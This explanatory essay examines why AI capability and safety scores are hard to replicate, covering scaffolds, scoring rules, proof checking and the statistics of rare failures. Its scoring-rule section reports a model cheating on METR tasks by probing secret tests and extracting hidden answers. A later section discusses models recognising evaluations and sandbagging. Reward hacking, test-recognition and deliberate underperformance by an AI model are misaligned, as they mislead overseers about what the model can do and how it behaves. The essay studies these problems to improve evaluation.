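A capability score depends not only on the model but also on the scaffold, the prompt, the budget and the rule for what counts as a success. Changing one part of this set-up can affect the score as much as switching to a newer model. Someone who repeats a test on the same weights but rebuilds the set-up may therefore get a very different score, even if nobody has made a mistake.

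### Scaffold

For agents, the scaffold often has the largest effect. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. The comparison covered three scaffolds, and according to The Decoder the scores ranged from about 55% to 72%. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences. The largest run-to-run standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on this benchmark was 1.8 points, and at that level two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 5 points only about once in twenty.

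A model's score depends partly on the tools its scaffold provides. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a scaffold that shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors, which works better than plain shell commands. Brand and Denain also found that some models often fail to call a scaffold's tools and then fail the task. Developers tune their models for some scaffolds more than others, so a good model can score poorly with an unfamiliar one. DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of the tasks with Brand and Denain's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with another scaffold. An outsider who got 33% could easily have suspected DeepSeek of exaggerating.

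The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from ARC Prize that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official scaffold. After every action, the software deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record of the game grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part.

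OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and, instead of dropping text, used "compaction", which means summarising a long conversation and continuing from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but it uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so it didn't invent them for the benchmark.

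ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with both approaches on unpublished games and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the "Standard" scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
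| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two figures in ARC Prize's summary, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap between the Standard scaffold and the adapter ranges from 36 to more than 80 points. Effort mattered a great deal with the Standard scaffold and hardly at all with the adapter, so a tester can't measure the effects of scaffold and effort separately and add them up.

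TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold, about eight times Sol's score. The newer model is therefore much better at these games, but the published comparison made its score look nearly thirteen times as high.

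The scaffold matters much less on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests how well models understand a codebase. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in OpenAI's Codex and 36.3 in the generic Mini-SWE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 30 in Mini-SWE-Agent. A gap of 3 points can still change a ranking. The leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code at 31.2, above Opus 4.6 in Mini-SWE-Agent, so a reader who ignored the scaffolds would conclude that Sonnet had beaten Opus.

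In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the developers' own scaffolds for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better than METR's defaults. One of those defaults, ReAct, is a very simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. A replicator can't apply a standard correction for the scaffold, because changing it may move the score by 80 points for one model and test and not at all for another.

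### Prompt and settings

On a simple quiz, the prompt seems to matter little. Epoch AI looked at four public programs that run the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Two of them tell the model to think step by step, and the four default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature with OpenAI's open gpt-oss model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

The Decoder attributed this range to the configuration, but Epoch AI itself says the differences were not statistically significant and that it sees similar variation when it repeats one set-up. Six points is only 12 questions. At 77%, a single run can have a standard deviation of up to 3 points, so two identical runs could easily differ by 6 points. The experiment doesn't show that the prompts are equivalent either, because it had too few questions to detect a real gap of 2 or 3 points. Ruling out a gap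 that small would take many more runs of each set-up.

In agent evaluations, one sentence in the prompt can decide whether a correct solution passes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which describes how Epoch runs the benchmark, explains why the prompt tells the model not to modify the project's tests. The grader uses the original tests, so a model that renames a function throughout the code, including in the tests, could fix the problem and still fail. The prompt also states the token budget, and the software tells the model after each turn how many tokens remain.

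The API used to reach a model can also affect its score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API, which a tester with a general-purpose program might not use.

### Budget and number of attempts

Mathematics offers a clear example of how a budget affects a score. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

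They also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the scaffold. Counting every attempt, it solved five:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success | In the benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

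According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all these attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI says the five settled conjectures are not a score, because some conjectures got more attempts and more money than others. A tester who repeated the $300 run should expect Astra to settle two conjectures again, since every attempt at conjectures 74 and 126 succeeded for less than $300, while every success on the other three cost at least that much. A mathematician who wants to know whether Astra can settle an old problem will care more about the five.

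Even a fixed dollar budget depends on a price list, so a replicator also needs the token counts. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test, so their software charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Failed attempts that the software stopped at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved conjecture 1 in this run, but the true cost was $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom later removed that success from the score. At the rates first used, the score would have been 4%. If OpenAI halved its prices, the same disproof would cost about $200 and would count.

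The correction is also imperfect, as they admit. When Astra had spent its actual $300 budget, its display showed only about $160, so it paced its work as if it still had money left.

Repeated attempts can solve more problems even if the budget for each attempt stays the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, by now an old model, solved 6 of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs, and that the two runs solved 8 between them. One run used the chat website and the other used Epoch AI's scaffold, so luck may not be the only reason the solved problems differed. A developer could truthfully report 13% for a single run or 17% for the two combined.

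### Scoring rule

Two testers can also agree on everything a model did and still publish different scores. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon with three ways of counting such attempts:

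| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest, though all three come from the same attempts, scored under different rules. Counting every attempt that involved cheating as a failure can make the result too low, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five working years.

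METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. If only one number can be reported, METR's usual rule is the most sensible, because a user who asks for working software has no use for a stolen answer. The 11.3 hours it produces would still be hard to replicate. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so a second tester with slightly different instructions might have fewer cheating attempts to classify.

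Even without cheating, automatic grading can make a score too low or too high. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. But METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would turn down many fixes that pass. Maintainers could therefore score a model higher on some tasks and lower on others, and the automatic score can't be used to work out what their score would be.

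Testers also sometimes leave out tasks that don't run on their computers. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks. If a model solves 70% of 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it would solve. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and expects the effect to be small, since earlier runs had solved 11 of them.

### Eliciting the best performance

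Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats it as an experiment in which the tester changes a prompt or setting, looks at what happens and tries again. A confusing instruction may need rewriting, or the model may do better with an answer format closer to what it is used to. The Network wants testers to record each change, the reason for it and how the result changed.

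Keeping the best of many prompts inflates a score in the same way as publishing the best of many runs. Suppose a tester runs 20 prompts once each on the same 125 tasks, and the model has a 60% chance of solving each task whichever prompt is used. Each result then has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the best of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will score about 68% on average. On fresh tasks, it would average 60%.

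The Network calls testing on the data used for tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to split the tasks into three sets that don't overlap:

- 2 to 5 tasks for trying things out by hand and reading the model's answers
- 70% to 80% of the tasks for comparing prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which the tester doesn't look at until the tuning is over

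With 500 tasks, that might mean 5, 370 and 125. If the tester wants to generalise to similar tasks, a score from 125 of the 500 tasks has twice the standard error of a score from all of them. A replicator also needs a list of the 125 tasks used. Lalonde and colleagues had to abandon part of their replication because nobody had published this kind of list. The Network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that the number of tasks in a set matters more than the percentage.

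Besides the log of changes, the guide recommends that testers keep the settings they tried and discarded, the model version and provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the scoring configuration, and a record of whether the safeguards were on. They should also keep the full transcripts, including those of any model used as a judge. With these records, a reader could see, for example, that the published configuration was the fortieth one tried. The guide formally excludes tests of agents, for which scaffolds matter most, although the Network says many of the guide's practices apply to them.

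To catch a badly configured service, the Network advises testers to check that their early results roughly match published scores and to investigate large differences. This is sensible, but a replicator who keeps fixing the set-up while the score is too low, and stops as soon as it matches, will tend to confirm whatever the developer published. Making these checks only on the tasks set aside for trying things out, and listing every fix, would reduce this bias.

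### Standard scaffold or best effort

A tester comparing several models can put them all in the same scaffold or look for the best set-up for each. The Center for AI Safety chose a single scaffold for its dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a coding test in which every model works through Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. With a shared scaffold, a difference between two scores can't come from one model having a better-engineered scaffold. The test is also much easier for others to repeat.

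However, running every model in the same software doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that deletes the reasoning probably hurts them more than a model that never relied on it. OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as its products, because customers get those settings. ARC Prize defends its minimal scaffold by arguing that a truly general AI shouldn't need special support. It wants to measure how well a model does without that support, and 62.7% is the right score for Astra on that measure.

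The result of best-effort testing depends partly on the tester. If one model got three weeks of tuning and another got two days, the difference in their scores would reflect the engineers' work as well as the models' abilities. Epoch AI also warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks fitting it to the benchmark. A tester could reduce both problems by fixing the effort in advance, for instance at 20 configurations per model, and by scoring the models on tasks not used for tuning. Something close to this happened with ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI worked on the public games and ARC Prize then tested the approach on unpublished ones, though with a newer model.

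Best-effort results are also harder to repeat, because the best scaffold is often a commercial product that its owner keeps changing. Anthropic changed Claude Code in the spring of 2026, for example, so two tests run a few weeks apart could have used different protocols. The Provider Adapter relies on hidden reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, and it works only as long as OpenAI offers the feature.

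Standard scaffolds change too, but their owners can number the versions. Epoch AI overhauled its SWE-bench Verified set-up in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It labelled the new set-up version 2.0.0, reran key models and removed older results from its default chart. Without the version number, a reader who compared a 2025 score from an old screenshot with a current one would credit the models with an improvement that came from the set-up.

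ARC Prize now reports scores from both a standard scaffold and a best-effort one, each clearly labelled, which is the best policy for testers who can afford it. If they can afford only one, a standard scaffold is better for comparing models or following a trend. A best-effort scaffold is better for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because an attacker won't stick to a standard scaffold, and a half-hearted test is weak evidence that a model can't do something.

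### Scores under a protocol and claims about a maximum

A complete protocol H consists of a scaffold, a prompt, a budget and a scoring rule. Others can replicate the claim "the model scores X under H" by running H on the same model.

"The model's maximum is X" is a claim about every protocol that uses the same tasks and scoring rule, including those nobody has written yet. A tester who has tried k protocols knows only the highest of k scores, and, apart from luck, the true maximum is at least that high. A replication can refute the claim if a second tester reliably scores above X, but it can't confirm the claim, because even if the second tester also searches and ends up at X, a third might find a better protocol.

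As far as anyone has shown, GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games is still an accurate score for the official scaffold. But changing two settings showed that it understated the most Sol could do by at least 25 points. The original 3% on FrontierMath Erdős also still stands, because it described only five named models with $300 per conjecture. But Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

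Repeated runs can suggest what share of problems a model could ever solve under one protocol. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 on a set of mathematics problems produced fewer and fewer new solutions, and the share it solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. Counting every problem solved by any model in any run gave 57%. These are good estimates of what more runs would add, but they don't cover better scaffolds or larger budgets.

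A result from free experimentation can become checkable once somebody turns it into a protocol. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price were the first to get GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of Epoch AI's unsolved mathematics problems. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch AI then repeated this in its own scaffold, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 could all solve the problem at least some of the time.

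Testers who want to make a claim about the upper limit of a model's capability can report how they searched for the best configuration. For example, they could write, "We chose the best of 40 configurations on 370 tasks, and it scored 66% on 125 other tasks." An outsider can then rerun that configuration, or repeat the search with 40 different ones to see whether any score higher.

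## Showing that a model can do something and showing that it cannot

An existence claim is a claim that a model can do something or sometimes does it, for example that it can settle an open mathematics problem or that it sometimes lies to users. One genuine, correctly graded example proves it. An absence claim is a claim that a model can't do something, or that it never or almost never does it. One example can refute "never", but no number of runs without an example can prove it, because the next run might produce the first. A claim about a model's maximum score is partly an absence claim, because it rules out any higher score.

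### Outputs that anyone can check

Some answers are easy to check even if nobody can run the model again. If a model factors 8,633 into 89 and 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm the answer, whether or not the model would find it again.

Proofs in Lean, the language that Epoch AI required for its Erdős conjectures, have the same advantage. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

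On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced most of the text, so nobody outside the company could give it the same problems again. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Outsiders could check those proofs by running the code, but they needed a mathematician who knew the field and had time to read the rest.

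Reading so many manuscripts is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 of them and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. That would have been better, because outsiders could have confirmed those results within hours while the others waited for a referee.

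Lean checks a proof only against the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one mathematicians care about. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. Someone also has to check that the code contains no placeholder for a missing step and adds no unproved assumptions.

A Lean proof can differ from the proof in the paper it accompanies even in a prominent case, such as OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize each. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the two proofs don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If Hansen is right,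 the claim that the model solved the problem still holds, but readers can't rely on the Lean check to confirm the paper's argument.

Without Lean, an existence claim depends on human graders, who can change their minds. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI said after expert feedback that at least five attempts were probably correct, while experts had rejected another that OpenAI had been confident was correct. The outcome was clearer in May, when a model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion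 paper to explain it, OpenAI (2026) reports.

A claim that a model can do something is much weaker if nobody outside can see the example. In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of another prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until others can read the proof, they can rely only on OpenAI's statement.

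### Genuine, unaided and new

A correct proof settles the mathematical question whoever wrote it, but the claim that a model can produce such proofs also requires evidence about where the proof came from. The same applies to behaviour that a computer can't check, such as a chatbot threatening a user. Someone has to show that the model wrote the text, that nobody gave it crucial help, and, for a capability claim, that it wasn't repeating a known answer.

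A screenshot is poor evidence that a transcript is genuine, since anyone can edit one. A full record of the request, including the system prompt, lets others see whether the user told the chatbot to play a villain. If the weights are public, a tester can compute how probable the text is under the model. The provider of a closed model can look for the exchange in its logs but may not want to confirm an embarrassing one. Epoch AI avoided this difficulty by repeating Barreto and Price's solution in its own scaffold, which gave it a new example from a source it controlled.

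The amount of human help behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts is in dispute. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who advises treating any such claim "as unverified" until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results. The Lean proofs are correct with or without human help, so his advice applies only to the claim that a model found them alone.

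OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about an earlier release in August 2026, states that OpenAI staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean proofs, while the model produced the mathematical arguments. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a person edited one of the October manuscripts, on the Riemann zeta function, for readability, and that this result and one other didn't follow the standard procedure. A more serious dispute concerns Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

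Even when a model reaches a correct answer without help, that answer may already have been published. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. The episode showed that the model could search the literature well, which is a different ability from solving open problems.

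Originality can also be a matter of degree. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's mathematical results combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (the number left after withdrawals) points out that a Lean proof can't show that a result is new or important.

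One success is enough to show that a model can do something, however often it fails, provided that luck alone couldn't produce the success. Guessing can't prove a conjecture, but on a question with four options a model that guesses will be right about 250 times in 1,000 attempts, so one correct answer is no evidence of knowledge. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the ones the model failed to solve. Those failures wouldn't weaken any of the Lean proofs, but without them nobody can tell how often the model succeeds. Dividing the 372 families of results by the 4,000 problems doesn't give a success rate, because a family can contain several results and many of the proofs haven't been checked yet.

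### When a repeat finds nothing

Many behaviours leave no proof that others can check, so people who doubt them try to produce them again. Suppose a researcher reports that a model threatens a user in 1% of runs. The chance that n independent runs all show nothing is 0.99 to the power of n, which is still 82% after 20 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the replicator needs 299 runs, the smallest n for which 0.99 to the power of n is at most 0.05.

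| True rate of the behaviour | Chance that 20 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | About one in a million | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 29,956 |

The true rate may also be lower than the published one. If the researcher saw one threat in 100 runs, the 95% interval for the rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%. People tend to write up a strange behaviour because they happened to see it, so published rates tend to be too high. A careful replicator would therefore plan for a rate well below the published 1%, and might need thousands of runs.

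A replicator who doesn't see the behaviour in 20 runs can't conclude that the original report was false. If the behaviour occurred in more than 14% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 runs would be over 95%. The replicator can therefore say that the rate is probably below 14%, which is compatible with the published rate of 1%.

Mathematics avoids this difficulty when the proof is available. Astra settled two of Epoch AI's Erdős conjectures, each in only one of three attempts. If its true success rate was one in three, a second tester who made three more attempts at either conjecture would have about a 30% chance of failing all three, but the Lean proofs would still be valid.

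### The rule of three

The same calculation, turned around, gives the most that a clean test can establish. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. All n runs are clean with probability (1 − p) to the power of n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

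For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a harmful answer put the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers at about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If people use the model a million times a day, that still allows up to 3,000 harmful answers a day. To get the bound down to one in a million, a tester needs about three million runs without a harmful answer. That would cost $30,000 at one cent per run, or $15 million for an agent's task at $5 per run.

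The 3,000 is the upper limit the test allows, so the real number could be much smaller or even zero. Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that didn't occur in a trial, and they have run into the same misunderstanding. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

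The rule also applies to subgroups, where the bound is looser. If 50 of the 1,000 clean runs were in Portuguese, the bound for Portuguese speakers is about 6%, twenty times the overall bound. Developers who publish only an overall figure can therefore leave some users with almost no assurance.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of many drug trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports zero events, and how many patients took part and for how long. Both questions apply to language models. If the judge marking the answers catches only 80% of the harmful ones, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8 × n), or 0.375% for 1,000 runs. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, the count would be zero however often that harm occurred.

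Once a tester finds a failure, the claim that the model never fails is false, but a claim about its failure rate can still hold. After one failure in n runs, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 4.7/n, so one harmful answer in 5,000 runs still supports the claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. This is a good reason to state a rate from the start, because a developer who has promised "never" must either withdraw the claim or explain the failure away.

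Developers can partly avoid the arithmetic by checking real use. *Missing data as data*, a paper on how to treat missing reports in statistics, argues that a count of zero is much stronger evidence if it covers nearly the whole population. A provider that screens almost all of its traffic for harmful answers can count them directly and hardly has to extrapolate. But the count depends on the accuracy of the provider's detector, and it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

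### Forecasting failures that the test was too small to show

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to learn more from a small test. Testers normally send each request once and record whether the answer was harmful. Two requests that were both refused then look equally safe, although one might get a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each request's probability of getting a harmful answer, either by sending it many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigned to certain words.

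They then looked at the riskiest requests. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. As n grows, Q(n) rises, because a larger set of requests is more likely to include a very bad one. Jones and colleagues found that the rise often follows a power law,

ln(1 / Q(n)) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten riskiest requests in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. It implies that every tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks ln(1/Q) by the same factor. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Then ln(1/Q) has fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, to two thirds of its value, and the forecast continues like this:

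| Number of requests (n) | ln(1 / Q) | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 12.9% |

A test that sent each of the 1,000 requests once would probably have found no harmful answers, yet the forecast for 100,000 requests includes one that gets a harmful answer about one time in eight. Tiny risks can also add up across many requests. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 50,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 86%.

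To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with what happened in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

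Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some were so far off that the average error corresponds to a factor of about 50. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but differs from the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. This took about a million answers, so it would be expensive for outsiders who pay for every request.

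The forecasts assume that real requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't learn from failed attempts, though they admit that real attackers may adapt. They checked forecasts only against sets up to a thousand times as large as the test. They expect the method to work for billions of requests, but forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody knows whether the riskiest requests still follow the same curve at that scale. The forecast is still more informative than a count of zero because it uses near misses that the count leaves out.

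### Inputs and effort outside the test

The rule of three bounds the average rate of harmful answers over the kind of request tested, but an attacker needs only one request that works. Suppose that one phrasing in 10,000 always gets a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 random requests would miss it 90% of the time, and the tester would correctly report that the rate is below 0.3%, since the true rate is 0.01%. But an attacker who found the phrasing would succeed every time and could post it online for others. Attackers also change their requests after each refusal, so their tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first.

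Weak elicitation has a similar effect on claims that a model lacks an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once OpenAI changed two settings, and thousands more runs with the official scaffold wouldn't have revealed that improvement.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and in one experimental training run at OpenAI it rose from 2% to 20.6%. How much this damages a safety result depends on which tests the model recognises. If a model recognises a random 20% of 1,000 test runs and always behaves well in those, the other 800 still give a bound of 3/800, or 0.375%, which is only slightly worse than the 0.3% from all 1,000. But if the model recognises exactly the requests on which it would otherwise misbehave, the bound doesn't apply to those requests. An overall rate of awareness can't distinguish these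 cases, so testers should report the rate separately for the scenarios that matter most. Even then, a count based on the model's written reasoning would miss cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

A model could also do badly on a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test doesn't correct this systematic error, because the model may hold back every time. Testers can look for unexpected gaps between a model's results on closely related tasks, or train it further on the task and see whether the ability appears unusually fast. Both methods can miss a model that holds back consistently, and outsiders usually can't retrain a closed model. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability, since a model can fail on purpose but, unless it cheats, can't solve a problem that is beyond it.

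### Absence claims that others can test

The claim "M is safe against attackers" can't be tested, because finding no failures doesn't prove it and a developer can dismiss any single failure as unrealistic. A testable claim states who the attackers are, what resources they have and how often they may succeed. An example is "Fewer than one in 20 experienced testers can get M to answer our list of forbidden questions, given ordinary API access and 40 hours each."

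The rate here is per tester, not per request, because one tester's requests aren't independent. If ten testers all fail, the rule for small numbers gives a 95% upper bound of 26% for the share of such testers who could succeed. Treating their 5,000 requests as independent would give a misleading bound of 0.06%. To support "fewer than one in 20", the developer needs 59 testers who all fail, which takes 2,360 hours of work.

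A replicator can then recruit another 59 people of the same kind:

| Testers who succeed, out of 59 | Conclusion about "fewer than one in 20" |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Supported |
| 1 to 6 | Not enough data |
| 7 or more | Contradicted, since this would happen less than 3% of the time at a rate of one in 20 |

Real attackers aren't bound by a test's conditions. A criminal group may have more than 40 hours, and someone may publish a new technique the week after the test. The usual remedy is a safety margin. A developer that expects serious attackers to spend 40 hours could let its testers spend 400, or could act as if the model had a dangerous ability before any test clearly shows it. Developers have to judge how large the margin should be, because nobody can measure attackers who haven't appeared yet. A claim with stated conditions is still better than a general assurance, because outsiders can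 show that it is wrong or argue that its conditions are too mild.

Astra's work on the Erdős conjectures tests this approach. In Epoch AI's benchmark run, the model did not settle conjecture 571 in one attempt with a $300 budget. That statement is still true, but concluding that the model couldn't settle the conjecture would have been wrong, because it did so in a further attempt that cost $617. Doubling the budget as a safety margin would have been enough for conjecture 548, where the success cost $363, if the tester had also made several attempts. For conjecture 571, it would have fallen $17 short.

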